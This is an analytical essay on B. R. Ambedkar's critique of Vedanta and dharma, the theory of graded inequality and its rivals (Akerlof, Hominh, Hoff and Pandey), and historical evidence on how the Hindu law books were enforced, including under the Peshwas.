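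Ambedkar considered the unity of all selves a much better basis for democracy than the belief that everyone is a child of God, because it "makes democracy an obligation of one and all". He did not explain why. Perhaps he thought that a father can favour one child over another, but an essence that everyone shares can hardly be worth more in one person than in another.

In this concession, Ambedkar said what would follow if everyone were part of brahman, but he did not say that everyone is. Stroud observes that Ambedkar never seemed attracted to rebuilding Vedanta in a democratic form.

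The printed title of the chapter, "Brahma is not Dharma. What good is Brahma?", makes Ambedkar sound more dismissive than he was. Stroud found a different title in Ambedkar's handwriting on the title page of a surviving draft. It asks why brahman "was not allowed to become the basis of Dharma", which implies that the doctrine of brahman was worth using and that somebody prevented its use. This title suits the chapter better, because Ambedkar blames the Brahmins, who accepted the doctrine without asking how they could then support inequality between Brahmin and Shudra or between man and woman. He revised the chapter so often that nobody can be sure which title he would have printed. But the editors report that he wrote the last six manuscript pages by hand, so the closing accusation is in his own words.

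### From one self to equal rights

Written out in order, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Every self is brahman, or a part of it.
2. Selves that share one essence have equal worth and a claim to the same liberty.
3. Anyone who accepts the doctrine should therefore reject ranking by birth.
4. The Brahmins who taught it went on ranking people by birth.
5. The doctrine therefore had no practical force.

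The second step is the weakest. "All this is brahman" covers dogs and stones as well as people, and nobody infers from it that stones should have political rights. In the Bhagavad Gita (5.18), Krishna says that the wise see the same in a learned Brahmin, a cow, an elephant, a dog and a Shvapaka, a member of one of the groups that Manu kept outside the village. The verse puts the dog, as well as the Shvapaka, on a level with the Brahmin. The word "parts" raises more problems, because in the Purusha Sukta the four varnas are all parts of one cosmic being, and Manu concluded that the Brahmin, who came from the mouth, was lord of the rest.

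Manu even taught the unity of selves. Near the end of the Manusmriti, he says that a person who recognises the Self in all created beings becomes even-minded towards all and enters brahman (12.125). In the next verse he promises rewards to a "twice-born man" who recites the book, apparently seeing no conflict between the unity of selves and caste distinctions.

The Upanishads' doctrine of karma makes the unity of all selves consistent with caste hierarchy. The Chandogya Upanishad, the source of "Thou art that", also teaches that people who behave well will be reborn as Brahmins, Kshatriyas or Vaishyas, and people who behave badly as dogs, pigs or Chandalas (5.10.7). A believer in karma can therefore accept that the same brahman is in everyone and still think that a Chandala deserves his position because of what he did in earlier lives.

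Defenders can cite a kinder story from the same Upanishad (4.4). A boy named Satyakama asks a teacher to accept him as a student and admits that he does not know who his father was. The teacher accepts him because he has told the truth, but also says that only a Brahmin would have spoken so honestly. The story may therefore mean that conduct makes someone a Brahmin, or only that it reveals who already is one. Ambedkar was right to expect a good deal of scraping and chipping, since a reformer who wanted equality from the Chandogya would have to keep "Thou art that", settle the meaning of Satyakama's story and discard the passage on rebirth.

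### Shankara and the two levels of reality

Ambedkar's main example of a teacher who upheld caste inequality was Shankara, the most influential philosopher of Vedanta, who also taught that brahman pervades everything. Ambedkar wrote that "only a lunatic" could be happy with such a contradiction. He cited no passage, but he could have used Shankara's commentary on the Brahma Sutras (1.3.34–38), which bars Shudras from seeking knowledge of brahman through the Veda. Shankara quotes Gautama's penalty of molten lead there with approval, though he lets Shudras learn from the epics and Puranas.

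Shankara's position was consistent, however, because he held that the world of separate persons is real only provisionally, until someone realises that there is nothing but brahman. Ranks belong to that provisional world, as do teachers, students and books. Ambedkar had attributed the belief that the world is unreal to Vedanta and said that Brahmaism rejected it, so he was accusing Shankara of failing to live up to Brahmaism, which Shankara did not hold.

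This defence keeps Shankara consistent, but it also means that his philosophy cannot support caste. If everything in worldly life is equally provisional, brahman supports Manu's ranks no more than it supports a democratic constitution. Shankara therefore needed another reason to exclude Shudras, and he took it from scripture. Ambedkar is then right that brahman was "not made the basis of Dharma", although this need not have been hypocrisy.

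A traditional story about Shankara makes the point more forcefully than Ambedkar did. On a street in Varanasi, Shankara tells a Chandala to get out of his way. The man asks whether he means the body, which is made of the same food as any other body, or the self, which is everywhere and cannot move. Shankara has no answer and honours the man as his teacher.

### Teachers who did not apply the doctrine

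People often fail to act on true beliefs, so the conduct of the Brahmins does not show that the doctrine of brahman was false or useless. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while he owned slaves, and abolitionists later quoted his words against slavery. The doctrine of brahman was likewise used against caste, so Ambedkar's statement that it "had no social effects" is too strong. Narayana Guru, a teacher of Vedanta in Kerala, belonged to a caste that Brahmins kept out of their temples. In 1888 he consecrated a temple to Shiva, which only Brahmins were supposed to do, and declared it a place where everyone could live as brothers without distinctions of caste.

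Ambedkar was asking whether the doctrine that all selves are one could be the foundation of a society's morality, so its historical record is relevant. Abolitionists could embarrass slaveholders with Jefferson's sentence that "all men are created equal" because he had written it about rights and government, but a Brahmin who believed in karma had no reason to be embarrassed by "Thou art that".

Ambedkar had made a similar point in his 1936 exchange with Gandhi, which The Anarchist Library reprints with *Annihilation of Caste*. Gandhi held that a Brahmin's calling and a scavenger's were equal in status and carried equal merit before God, but that everyone should follow his ancestral calling, which meant that a scavenger still had to be a scavenger. Ambedkar replied that the saints too had taught equality, but only before God. He called this "a very different and a very innocuous proposition"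 from teaching that people are equal to one another, and said that nobody found it dangerous to believe.

Gandhi also argued that people should judge a religion by its best followers. Ambedkar agreed, but asked why the best were so few. He refused to believe that most Hindus were incapable of morality, so he concluded that they had learned a wrong ideal. He overlooked another possibility, that they had a good ideal but a strong interest in ignoring it, though elsewhere in his reply he explained the behaviour of many Brahmins by such an interest.

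Ambedkar's own writings suggest another reason the doctrine changed so little. In *Philosophy of Hinduism* he had traced brotherly feeling to shared meals and ceremonies rather than to sermons, and sermons about brahman would presumably be no better at producing it than any others. But in the riddle he wrote that fraternity has its origin in religion "beyond dispute", and he never reconciled the two accounts.

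### When common and particular duties conflict

Common dharma looks like a more promising foundation, because a duty not to harm guides action without requiring a theory of the self. But a common duty can conflict with a particular one, and a person who owes both has to know which comes first.

Dhand (2002), in *The Dharma of Ethics, the Ethics of Dharma*, asks whether scholars should give up the idea of a universal ethics in Hinduism. She finds that Western moral philosophy and Hindu thought start from different assumptions, particularly about personal and social identity. Varshney (2023), whose *Decolonial AI Alignment* bases a proposal for AI on particular dharma, quotes her as saying that in the social world there is "no such thing as 'a person' per se", and that there are instead fathers, students, kings and Shudras, who need different codes of conduct. Dhand still thinks it would be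 hasty to abandon the idea of a universal ethics in Hinduism, and she searches the epics for ideas close to one.

Her point about identity also suggests an answer to Ambedkar's riddle. The person who owes duties has parents, an occupation and a rank, but the self that everyone shares has none of these. Hindu thinkers could therefore believe in a shared self without changing the duties they assigned to each person.

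In *The Philosophy of the Bhagavad-gītā*, a chapter of his history of Indian philosophy, Surendranath Dasgupta quotes S. K. Maitra's view that the common duties are the foundation of the caste duties. A Brahmin who performs a sacrifice, for instance, must not steal what he offers. Dasgupta objects that, if so, the common duties would prevail when the two conflict, but he knows of "hardly any instance" in which they did.

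One of Dasgupta's cases is the story of Shambuka, which Ambedkar had also used. Shambuka, a Shudra, practises ascetic penances in a forest, although only the higher castes are allowed to. When a Brahmin's infant son dies, Shambuka's offence is blamed, and King Rama beheads him. Shambuka has harmed nobody by any ordinary standard, and asceticism is an extreme form of the control of the senses that Manu asks of all four varnas. Rama has a common duty not to harm him, but as king he must also enforce caste duties, and he puts that duty first. Dasgupta concludes in *The Ethics of the Gitā and the Buddhist Ethics* that common duties were binding only where they did not conflict with caste duties.

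The Mimamsa school worked out the logic of such cases for animal sacrifice, where a general ban on violence conflicts with a specific command to kill. *General and specific rules in Mīmāṃsā* (2020) explains that the commentator Kumarila preferred to narrow the ban rather than let the command override it. He took the ban to forbid violence that a person wants for its own sake, not violence that is only a means to something else, so the priest breaks no rule. If someone extended this reasoning to Shambuka, the duty not to harm would never have protected him, and Rama would have nothing to regret.

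Sequeira, writing in the *Journal of Dharma*, finds that the Gita also puts the duties of varna and stage of life above common ones. Baxi (1983), in *Morality, Authority and Society*, describes how this affects individuals in the epics. They feel in conscience that the general duties matter more, but they have to follow their caste duties, and they suffer guilt and depression. Ideas such as karma, acting without desire for results and the immortality of the soul then help them decide in favour of caste duty. Krishna tells Arjuna that he may fight because the self cannot kill or die. In the Gita, a doctrine about the self does have a practical effect, but that effect is to support a warrior's duty.

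### What a defender can say about the conflicts

Exceptions alone do not discredit an ethic. Most people think a surgeon may cut a patient and a soldier may sometimes kill. A particular duty can also leave much of a common duty intact. Balkaran and Dorn (2022) compare the rules of combat in Hindu scripture with international humanitarian law and find them remarkably similar, so a warrior who had to fight was still limited in how he could fight.

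Some Hindus also put the duties in the opposite order. According to an essay on Sahapedia, an online encyclopedia of Indian culture, Krishna teaches that a person may discard a small dharma for a great one if they conflict. The essay cites his command to abandon all dharmas and take refuge in him alone (18.66). This reading would greatly help a reformer, but in that verse Krishna asks for devotion to himself and does not mention the common duties. Arjuna responds by going to fight, as his caste duty required.

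A list of universal duties therefore cannot settle the dispute between Ambedkar and the defenders of dharma. Manu gives such a list, and even the most rigid believer in caste could accept one. The high-caste villagers who shut the Balais out of the wells were harming them, but if caste duty comes first, the duty not to harm does not protect the Balais when the two duties conflict. A reformer would have to add that the common duties override any duty that depends on birth. He could still keep the particular duties of doctors and parents, which have other grounds.

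He would still have to say what the common duties mean. Manu lists five, and none is a duty to treat people as equals. One is purity, and the priests who poured curd and cow-dung into the tank at Mahad believed they were purifying it.

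## Graded inequality and why caste lasts

Most Hindus ranked below the Brahmins, so Ambedkar had to explain why they had never united to end caste. His answer was that caste is a system of *graded inequality*, with many ranks, in which everyone above the lowest rank has someone to look down on. In a two-sided hierarchy, by contrast, such as masters and slaves, the people on the lower side share one grievance and have no privileges to protect.

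Religious belief plays little part in this explanation. If rank alone can hold caste together, destroying faith in the shastras might not be enough to end it.

### Why the lower castes did not combine

In section 21 of *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar told the Lahore reformers that their task was "well-nigh impossible" and gave two main reasons. The first was that the Brahmins, the country's intellectual class, would oppose them. He quoted the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey's remark that a man who becomes Pope has no wish to be a revolutionist, which Ambedkar thought even truer of a man born a Brahmin. The second reason was that each caste "takes its pride and its consolation" in being above some other caste. If a caste claimed the right to dine and marry with the caste above it, its members would drop the claim when told that they would have to grant the same right to the castes below.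 Ambedkar thought Karl Marx's slogan that workers had nothing to lose but their chains was useless for rousing Hindus against caste, because most castes had something to lose.

He worked the argument out more fully in "The Triumph of Brahmanism", a chapter in the third volume of the *Writings and Speeches*, using Manu's law of marriage (3.13). A Brahmin man may marry a woman of any varna. A Kshatriya may marry from his own varna and the two below it, a Vaishya from his own and the one below, and a Shudra only from his own. A Kshatriya resents the Brahmins, who take Kshatriya women as wives and give none of their own in return, but Ambedkar thought he would still refuse to join the Vaishyas and Shudras in a revolt. He suffers less than they do because he can take wives from the two varnas below his own. A successful revolt would raise him to the Brahmins' level, but it would also let Vaishya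 and Shudra men marry Kshatriya women, which he would feel as a fall.

Ambedkar considered only the men's interests in this example. The same rule lets a Brahmin woman marry into one varna and a Shudra woman into four, so women of higher rank have fewer choices of husband. Earlier in the chapter he estimated that women and Shudras together made up about 75% of the population, but he did not ask whether they might have united.

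Ambedkar argued on page 320 that plain inequality "does not last long" because it makes everyone below discontented and gives them a common enemy. Graded inequality, he argued, does neither. He described it as a system of "permitting a share in the spoils" to people who might otherwise attack it. Besides the graded fines, he cited Manu's rules for visitors to a Brahmin's house (3.110–112). Only another Brahmin counts as a guest. A Kshatriya may eat after the Brahmins have finished, and a Vaishya or Shudra may eat with the servants. The Kshatriya is therefore treated as inferior to the Brahmins but superior to the other two.

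Ambedkar made the argument most boldly in *Untouchables or the Children of India's Ghetto*, a manuscript that the editors printed in the fifth volume. He counted five grades: the highest, the higher, the high, the low and the lower, meaning the four varnas and the untouchables. All the others resent the highest, he wrote, but they "will not combine" because each fears that the grade below will rise to its level. If Hindu society had rested on plain inequality, he argued, it "would have been over-thrown long ago" (page 116).

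In the third-volume manuscript, Ambedkar wrote that graded inequality prevents general discontent, while in the fifth-volume manuscript he wrote that everyone below the Brahmins is discontented but will not act together. The second account is more plausible, since nothing in his marriage example stops the Kshatriya from being angry.

Ambedkar's claim that plain, two-sided inequality would soon have fallen is too strong. Slavery in the American South lasted for more than two centuries, and it took a civil war to end it. A defender could reply that the South was not two-sided, because poor whites stood between the planters and the slaves. But if almost every real hierarchy has middle ranks, hardly any two-sided ones are left to compare with caste, and nobody can say how long they usually last. Ambedkar also wrote as if somebody had designed the gradation, calling it "full of low cunning". His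 argument does not need a designer, since a hierarchy that developed many ranks by chance would divide its victims just as well.

### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a society has four ranks of equal size, which hold 8, 4, 2 and 0 units of goods. Ending the hierarchy would give each rank an equal share of 3.5 units. The third rank would gain 1.5 units and the lowest would gain 3.5, so if people care only about goods, half the society has a reason to revolt.

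Now suppose people also enjoy having others beneath them, and each rank below their own is worth *v* units to them. The third rank's position is then worth 2 + *v*. Its members are better off defending the hierarchy if this is more than 3.5, so *v* must be more than 1.5.

| Rank | Units held | Change in goods if the hierarchy ends | Change including the value of rank | Change if *v* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
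| Top | 8 | −4.5 | −4.5 − 3*v* | −10.5 |
| Second | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 − 2*v* | −4.5 |
| Third | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 − *v* | −0.5 |
| Lowest | 0 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +3.5 |

When *v* is 2, the lowest rank stands alone, as Ambedkar said the untouchables did. The third rank gives up 1.5 units of goods to keep one group beneath it.

Merging the ranks into two halves, with 6 units per rank in the upper half and 1 in the lower, keeps the total at 14. Nobody in the lower half has anyone beneath them, so each of them gains 2.5 units from a revolt, however large *v* is. The society is still very unequal, but half its members now want to end the hierarchy instead of a quarter.

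The example also shows that Ambedkar's argument needs strong assumptions. The third rank owns only 2 units, so having one group to look down on must be worth at least three quarters of that to it. The calculation also leaves out the pain of being looked down on. If each rank above causes as much pain as each rank below gives pleasure, the third rank, with two ranks above it and one below, gains from ending the hierarchy whatever the value of *v*. Ambedkar's argument therefore works only if people in the middle care much more about those below them than about those above. He believed that they did, writing that the Shudra prefers to suffer the Brahmins' indignities rather than join the untouchables "for a general levelling down".

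### Hominh's general theory

In *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality*, the philosopher Hominh (2024) developed Ambedkar's idea into a general theory of oppression. Many philosophers describe oppression as a relation between two groups, such as men and women or capitalists and workers. Hominh thinks a graded model often explains more. He defines graded inequality as a hierarchy of several groups with unequal rights, privileges and duties, in which a group's place also depends on how close it comes to the norm set by the highest group. The Brahmins set that norm among castes. Besides guarding its place, a caste that wants to rise will therefore try to become more like the Brahmins, and so will accept their standard.

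Hominh describes two mechanisms that keep such a hierarchy stable. One is *group interest*, since every group above the bottom would lose its advantage over those below if the hierarchy ended. He finds the same pattern in capitalism, where skilled workers have protected their bargaining position against unskilled ones. This mechanism cannot work with only two groups, because the lower group has no advantage to protect.

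He adds that this interest is real even when nobody is aware of it, but that it is not a group's true interest, because Shudras would be far better off without caste. In the invented example, a third rank that values its position at 2 loses from abolition if that value counts and gains if it does not, so Hominh needs a reason for leaving it out. One possible reason is that people learned from the hierarchy to want someone beneath them, and might stop wanting this once the hierarchy was gone.

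Hominh's other mechanism is *affective misdirection*, in which emotions that could drive a revolt are directed elsewhere. People hope to rise in rank instead of hoping for a society without ranks. They get angry at a neighbouring group, as when workers who have lost their jobs blame immigrants. He accepts that this can also happen in a two-sided hierarchy but thinks it is easier to see in a graded one. In *Caste in Stone*, the economists Hoff and Pandey (2026) report an Indian case of misdirected hope. Formerly untouchable castes tell stories in which they lost a high rank through an accident or a trick. The stories justify these castes' own rise without challenging caste itself.

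Hominh illustrates misdirected anger with Ambedkar's description of caste as "an ascending scale of hatred and a descending scale of contempt". Hoff and Pandey, quoting the line secondhand, have "reverence" instead of "hatred". Ambedkar may have used both versions, but only "hatred" supports the idea of misdirected anger, because a caste that revered those above it would have no anger to misdirect.

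One of the three objections Hominh answers is that ranks elsewhere are much less clear than in caste. Nobody can say, for instance, how all the groups that suffer under patriarchy rank against one another. He replies that caste, like a frictionless plane in physics, is useful as a simple case that shows a mechanism at work. He adds that groups may compete even harder to be above one another where ranks are unclear, and that if a system has several kinds of inequality, one can study the ranks in each kind separately.

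Caste is less clear-cut than this reply suggests. In *Caste, Class and Stratification in India*, the economist Ashwini Deshpande puts the number of jatis at roughly 4,000 to 6,000. She writes that people in any one place usually agree on which castes are at the top and the bottom, but many castes in between make competing claims about their rank. Caste therefore works less well as an idealized model, but the disputes support Hominh's point about competition. Two castes that each rank the other lower can both enjoy feeling superior, so disputed ranks may give more people a reason to defend the hierarchy.

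Another objection is that graded inequality is only a new name for intersectionality, the idea that forms of oppression such as race and sex combine to produce distinct experiences. Hominh answers that a single form of oppression can have many grades, and that two forms can intersect even if each has only two sides. He is right that the ideas differ, and understanding Manu's marriage rule requires both, because it grades men by varna but affects a Brahmin woman quite differently from her brother.

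The last objection is that the theory ranks people's suffering, which seems crude and may set victims against each other. Hominh replies that he ranks positions in a structure. A group in the middle can suffer in ways a lower one does not, as when Americans treat Asian Americans as foreigners. This is a fair answer about race in the United States, but it fits caste less well because Hominh also writes that Dalits suffer the most intense forms of oppression, as Ambedkar believed.

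Hominh describes and illustrates how the mechanisms could work but does not measure how strong they are. There are also several competing explanations for why caste lasts.

### The fear of being outcast

The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) how caste rules could survive even if nobody liked them. In his model, people treat as outcasts both anyone who breaks a caste rule and anyone who keeps dealing with the offender. A shopkeeper who would gladly serve a Dalit refuses because his other customers would leave him, fearing the loss of their own friends and trade. Each person obeys because he expects the others to, and their obedience confirms his expectation. A group large enough to trade among themselves could break the rule together, though anyone who broke it alone would be ruined.

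Ambedkar had noticed the same threat, writing in section 19 of *Annihilation of Caste* that a Hindu "is sure to be outcasted if he broke caste". Press reports from 1952 and 1953, which the editors found with the manuscript on untouchables, describe something similar in villages near Madurai in south India. After Dalits at Mankulam took water from a public tank, employers denied them work, and shopkeepers refused to sell them food for two days. At Kottagudi, a court convicted a barber for refusing to cut a Dalit boy's hair, and caste Hindus warned the Dalits that they would all be fined if any of them went to him again. Punishing anyone who broke caste rules is close to Akerlof's mechanism, although at Kottagudi the caste Hindus threatened the customers instead of the barber.

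Akerlof's model and graded inequality call for different remedies. If caste lasts because people fear being outcast, as in Akerlof's model, reformers mainly have to assure them that enough others will break the rules with them. Such assurances will not help if people in the middle benefit from their rank and would rather keep the rules.

The model explains less well why the rules rank people. It could equally support a rule that ranks nobody, such as one requiring everyone to wear blue on Mondays. In the model, when everyone's expectations are correct, nobody breaks the rules and so nobody is punished, but the Madurai reports describe many beatings. Outcasting probably explains much everyday obedience, but not why some villagers seem eager to enforce Dalits' low rank.

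### Land and force

A poor man may stay loyal to a hierarchy simply because rebellion is dangerous. In the invented example, suppose that each rank loses *c* units through beatings and lost work if it revolts. The third rank will then not revolt if *v* + *c* exceeds 1.5. An observer who sees only that it does not revolt cannot tell whether pride or fear is the cause.

The fear was reasonable. Hoff and Pandey write that untouchables had no right to own land or sell in markets before independence. High castes can still impose a "social boycott" on a Dalit who defies them, cutting off work, water and food. Control of water matters even without a boycott. Hoff and Pandey cite a 1997–98 study of 120 north Indian villages, in which low-caste farmers had yields 45% higher where low-caste people owned the irrigation water than where high-caste people did.

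Ambedkar himself gave an account based on force in "The Triumph of Brahmanism". He argued that Brahmins and Kshatriyas fought long wars over status until the Brahmins saw that they could not beat armed men and allied with them against the two lower varnas. He found this alliance in the Shatapatha Brahmana, an ancient text on ritual, where a goat stands for the Brahmins, a horse for the Kshatriyas and one ass for the Vaishyas and Shudras together. By placing the ass between the other two, the priest "makes them submissive". The accounts of the wars come mostly from legends, so they are poor evidence of what happened. But the ritual text puts the two lower varnas on one side, which on Ambedkar's own theory should have helped them to unite. If they did not, the alliance of priests and soldiers may explain it better than the lower varnas' pride.

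Patterns of land ownership also weaken Ambedkar's description of the Shudras as the "police force of the Brahmins". Deshpande points out that Brahmins rank highest in ritual purity everywhere, but the dominant caste in a district is often the one with the most land or political influence. Some landowning castes now belong to the official category of Other Backward Classes, which roughly covers the old Shudra ranks. A farmer from such a caste who keeps Dalits away from a well may be protecting his own supply of cheap labour, without considering the Brahmins at all. Ambedkar also overstated his case when he wrote that atrocities against untouchables "are all the doings of the Shudras", because Brahmins and Rajputs, a Kshatriya caste, were among the villagers who drove out the Balais.

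### Marriage and caste networks

Ambedkar had defined caste by marriage within the group, and in section 20 of *Annihilation of Caste* he called intermarriage "the real remedy" because only shared kin could end the feeling of being strangers. Deshpande names marriage within the group and the illegal but persistent practice of untouchability as the two main ways caste reproduces itself. Hoff and Pandey cite surveys finding that 95% of Indian marriages are within a caste. They also describe a study of nearly 800 matrimonial advertisements in a West Bengal newspaper, in which families strongly preferred a match from their own caste even though about half the prospective brides and grooms had been to college.

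Marriage within caste explains how castes stay separate, but not why one ranks above another. It does make Shudras and Dalits less likely to unite, since a Shudra with no Dalit relatives has less reason to take a Dalit's side.

Castes also help their members to find jobs, borrow money and get through bad times, and these benefits do not depend on having a lower caste beneath them. Hoff and Pandey give an example from Bombay, where English became much more valuable for office work after India opened its economy in 1991. The share of working-class girls at English-language schools rose from 13% to 40% during the decade, while the share of boys rose only from 20% to 35%. Boys could expect a job through their caste network, and their families were reluctant to weaken it by sending them into other work, but girls had no such network. A man might therefore defend his caste even if he had no wish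 to look down on anyone.

### What people give up for rank

The clearest evidence for graded inequality would be people giving up money to keep others below them. In a 2023 field experiment that Hoff and Pandey describe, Oh offered jobs to casual labourers in rural India. Men were less willing to accept a job if it included even ten minutes of a task associated with another caste, especially a lower one. They needed the day's wages, so their refusals suggest that they valued their rank.

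Rules about dress suggest the same thing. According to one of the 1952 reports in Ambedkar's manuscript, a village official near Madurai made two young Dalits take off their shirts on a festival day, lie flat on the ground and go home in loincloths. Hoff and Pandey write that four Rajput boys in Gujarat beat a Dalit boy in 2018 for wearing leather shoes. A Dalit who wears a shirt or shoes takes nothing from caste Hindus, but makes it harder to see who ranks above whom.

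Other experiments support Ambedkar less. In a series of games in which men chose how to divide money with a partner, high-caste men typically gave up money to end up with more than their partner, but low-caste men generally did not. Ambedkar supposed that most people share this concern with relative standing, in which case it should have appeared in both groups.

Dalits are not generally bad at cooperating, either. Hoff and Pandey ran a game in ten north Indian villages in which two men did best if both chose a joint venture, but a man who chose it alone lost half his stake. By the last round, 73% of low-caste pairs had settled on the joint venture, compared with 32% of high-caste pairs. The high-caste men seem to have taken an early loss as an insult and retaliated.

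A different game showed less solidarity among Dalits. One player could trust another with money, and a third could then pay to punish the second for cheating. When the victim belonged to the third player's own caste, high-caste men imposed about 8.8 rupees of extra punishment on cheats and low-caste men about 4.6. When the victim came from another caste, the difference disappeared. Hoff and Pandey suggest that the high castes had weakened Dalit communities by keeping them out of temples and schools and forbidding them to hold large weddings. If so, the lowest castes may find it hard to unite because of what others did to them, rather than because they want to protect any privilege.

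Recorded violence against Dalits and tribal groups in 2001–2010 was higher where their standard of living rose relative to that of the high castes. This pattern is consistent with people attacking those who threaten their rank. But richer victims may also own more worth stealing, or be more willing to go to the police.

Most of this research does not examine the Shudras, who are in the middle of the caste scale. The games compare Dalits with high castes such as Brahmins and Rajputs, and the crime study measures the distance between the same two ends of the scale. Ambedkar's argument depends on whether Shudras value having Dalits beneath them more than they resent the Brahmins above them.

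### When the middle castes rebelled

The non-Brahmin movements are the best historical test, because people from the middle ranks did organise against the top. Deshpande notes that the nineteenth-century reformer Jotiba Phule spoke of Shudras and untouchables together as the *Bahujan*, or majority. The lower castes are still a majority. In a survey of 2021–22, the Other Backward Classes made up about 46% of India's population and Dalits about 20%, while the groups outside all the official categories, who are mostly upper caste, made up 24%. In Madras, the non-Brahmin Justice Party won the 1920 elections and later reserved government posts for non-Brahmins.

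Ambedkar knew about these movements and counted them as evidence for his theory. The Non-Brahmin Party, which he dated to 1919–1935, tried to unite the Shudras, the untouchables and the tribal groups against the Brahmins. The Communists then tried to unite them as workers. In both cases, he wrote, "the solidarity has failed to come", and the Shudras remained more hostile to the untouchables than to the Brahmins. He named no events or places to support this, and as a leader of the untouchables he was not a neutral witness.

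The movements refute the idea that graded inequality keeps everyone in the middle quiet. They are compatible with a narrower version, in which people in the middle rebel to bring down those above them but stop before they have to raise those below. In the invented example, suppose that the top three ranks agree to share all 14 units equally and keep the lowest rank beneath them. The third rank goes from 2 units to about 4.7 and still has someone to look down on, so it gains however large *v* is. When *v* is 2, it has reason to fight both for this change and against full equality. The second rank would lose from the change because it would no longer be above the third, so it would rather share the top position with the top rank alone.

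Each rank therefore wants to end the privileges of the ranks above it but keep its own over the ranks below. This fits Ambedkar's remark that the Shudra "is anxious to pull down the Brahmin" but will not let the untouchable rise to his level. It is also a problem for his advice in *Annihilation of Caste* to destroy belief in the shastras. A Shudra who stops believing in Manu no longer has a reason to honour Brahmins, but he may still want to keep Dalits away from his well.

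## Whether the law books governed life before British rule

Ambedkar's advice to destroy belief in the shastras assumes that they shaped Hindu life, but many historians doubt that the law books ever worked as law. A book might be said to govern a society if courts apply it, rulers cite it, customs match it, or people take their ideals from it, and any one of these can be true without the others. English judges, for example, never sentenced anyone under the Sermon on the Mount, but many English people would have called it the best guide to how to live.

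### Courts and local custom

Donald Davis, in *Law and “Law Books” in the Hindu Tradition*, argues that courts before British rule seldom applied the law books directly. The working law was *achara*, the custom of a particular place or group. In theory, a text overrode any custom that contradicted it, but Davis thinks such conflicts were rare because custom and the texts mostly dealt with different matters. He cites Ludo Rocher, another historian of Hindu law, whose essay *Law Books in an Oral Culture* (2013) describes how hard the British found it to administer Hindu law after they decided to do so in 1772.

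On this view the law books came largely from custom. Davis quotes Patrick Olivelle, who edited the Manusmriti, as calling dharmashastra an "expert tradition" that reflects on custom. Scholars took customs they knew, arranged them into a system and filled the gaps. Manu's interest rates, which rise evenly as rank falls, look more like a scholar's scheme than rates lenders would have worked out themselves.

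Manu himself allows for local law. He tells the king to inquire into the laws of castes, districts, guilds and families and to settle the law of each (8.41). The king must also enforce the practices of virtuous twice-born men if they do not conflict with the customs of countries, families and castes (8.46). A judge who followed a guild's own rule could therefore cite Manu in support.

Davis admits that little evidence survives about how these local systems worked, so "seldom" is partly an inference from the lack of evidence. An inscription of 1118 from the Chola kingdom in south India records one exception, in which learned Brahmins consulted the law texts to decide which trades were open to the Rathakaras, craftsmen whom the texts treat as a mixed caste. The anthropologist C. J. Fuller argued that India's modern Supreme Court still reasons much as the old pandits did. Davis replies that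 Fuller took for granted that direct use of the texts was normal. One inscription is not enough to support that assumption, but it shows that the texts could settle a question of rank when people consulted them.

Davis would look for the influence of the law books more "in schools than in courts". Educated men learned a way of thinking about law from the books and then helped to settle local disputes. Legal terms from dharmashastra appear in inscriptions that cite no text, and writers in Java modelled whole legal codes on it. This influence was real, but it does not show that kings carried out Manu's penalties or that many Shudras suffered the punishment with hot oil.

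### What kings claimed

Kings often said they upheld varna. A second-century CE inscription in a cave at Nashik in western India praised the late king Gautamiputra Satakarni for stopping the mixing of the four varnas. A copper plate of 571 from Valabhi in Gujarat praised an earlier king for following the rules of "Manu and other sages". The emperor Harsha's Banskhera plate of 628 credited his father with keeping the varnas and the stages of life in order.

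These descriptions are compliments, and the same families did not always fit them. A later king of Gautamiputra's dynasty married the daughter of a Shaka ruler. The Shakas were foreigners whom Manu counts among the Kshatriyas who had sunk to the rank of Shudras (10.43–44). The Chinese pilgrim Xuanzang, who met Harsha, wrote that he was a Vaishya, and under Manu's rules a Vaishya should not be king.

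So the inscriptions are poor evidence of what rulers did, but better evidence of how they wanted to be seen. A poet who praises a king for preventing the mixture of varnas expects his audience to approve.

### Caste enforcement under the Peshwas

The evidence that a government enforced caste is much stronger for eighteenth-century western India. The Peshwas were hereditary chief ministers who came to rule the Maratha state and lost it to the British in 1818. They were Chitpavan Brahmins, but ruling was the work of Kshatriyas, which Manu allows a Brahmin to do only in hard times.

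In 1746, according to the historian Parimala V. Rao, the authorities punished Govind Hari Patwardhan, himself a Chitpavan, for employing an untouchable woman as a maidservant. Narayanrao, who was Peshwa in 1772–73, ordered the Prabhus, a caste of scribes who claimed to be Kshatriyas, to perform no Vedic rituals and to visit only the temples that Shudras used. In *Caste, Gender and the State in Eighteenth Century Maharashtra*, Uma Chakravarti used the Peshwas' records to show that the state forbade untouchables to approach the temple of the god Vithoba. The temple also housed a shrine to Chokhamela, so the order kept Mahars away from a saint of their own caste. *Legalising and Enforcing Socio-Religious Norms*, a thesis on the Maratha state from 1674 to 1818, finds that women of the lower castes fared worst, both in daily life and before the law.

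The order about the Prabhus shows why a ruler was needed to apply the law books. The books set out the ranks and the rules for each, including many things a Shudra may not do, but they cannot settle whether a particular family of clerks in Pune is Shudra. The government had to decide that, and its decision could depend on who had influence with the ruler.

In *Annihilation of Caste*, Ambedkar wrote that under the Peshwas an untouchable could not use a public street when a Hindu was coming, in case his shadow polluted the Hindu. The untouchable had to wear a black thread on his wrist or neck as a warning. In Poona (now Pune), the capital, he had to drag a broom behind him to sweep away his footprints and hang a pot from his neck to spit in. Ambedkar gave no source for this, though he cited a newspaper by name and date for his next example, the Balais. The broom and the pot have become the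 most famous details of Peshwa rule, but the orders on servants, rites and temples are safer evidence.

Even under the Peshwas, many matters went to a local gathering. A letter of 1769–70 from the Peshwa's secretariat, published in English by World History Commons, concerns a woman named Chimabai, who insisted on burning herself with her dead husband. According to her father-in-law, a village accountant, those who met to consider this included his relatives, the headman, the heads of the merchants, the hereditary township servants and the local Brahmins. Manu would have given them limited guidance, since he tells a widow to live on in chastity (5.157–158) and does not mention burning.

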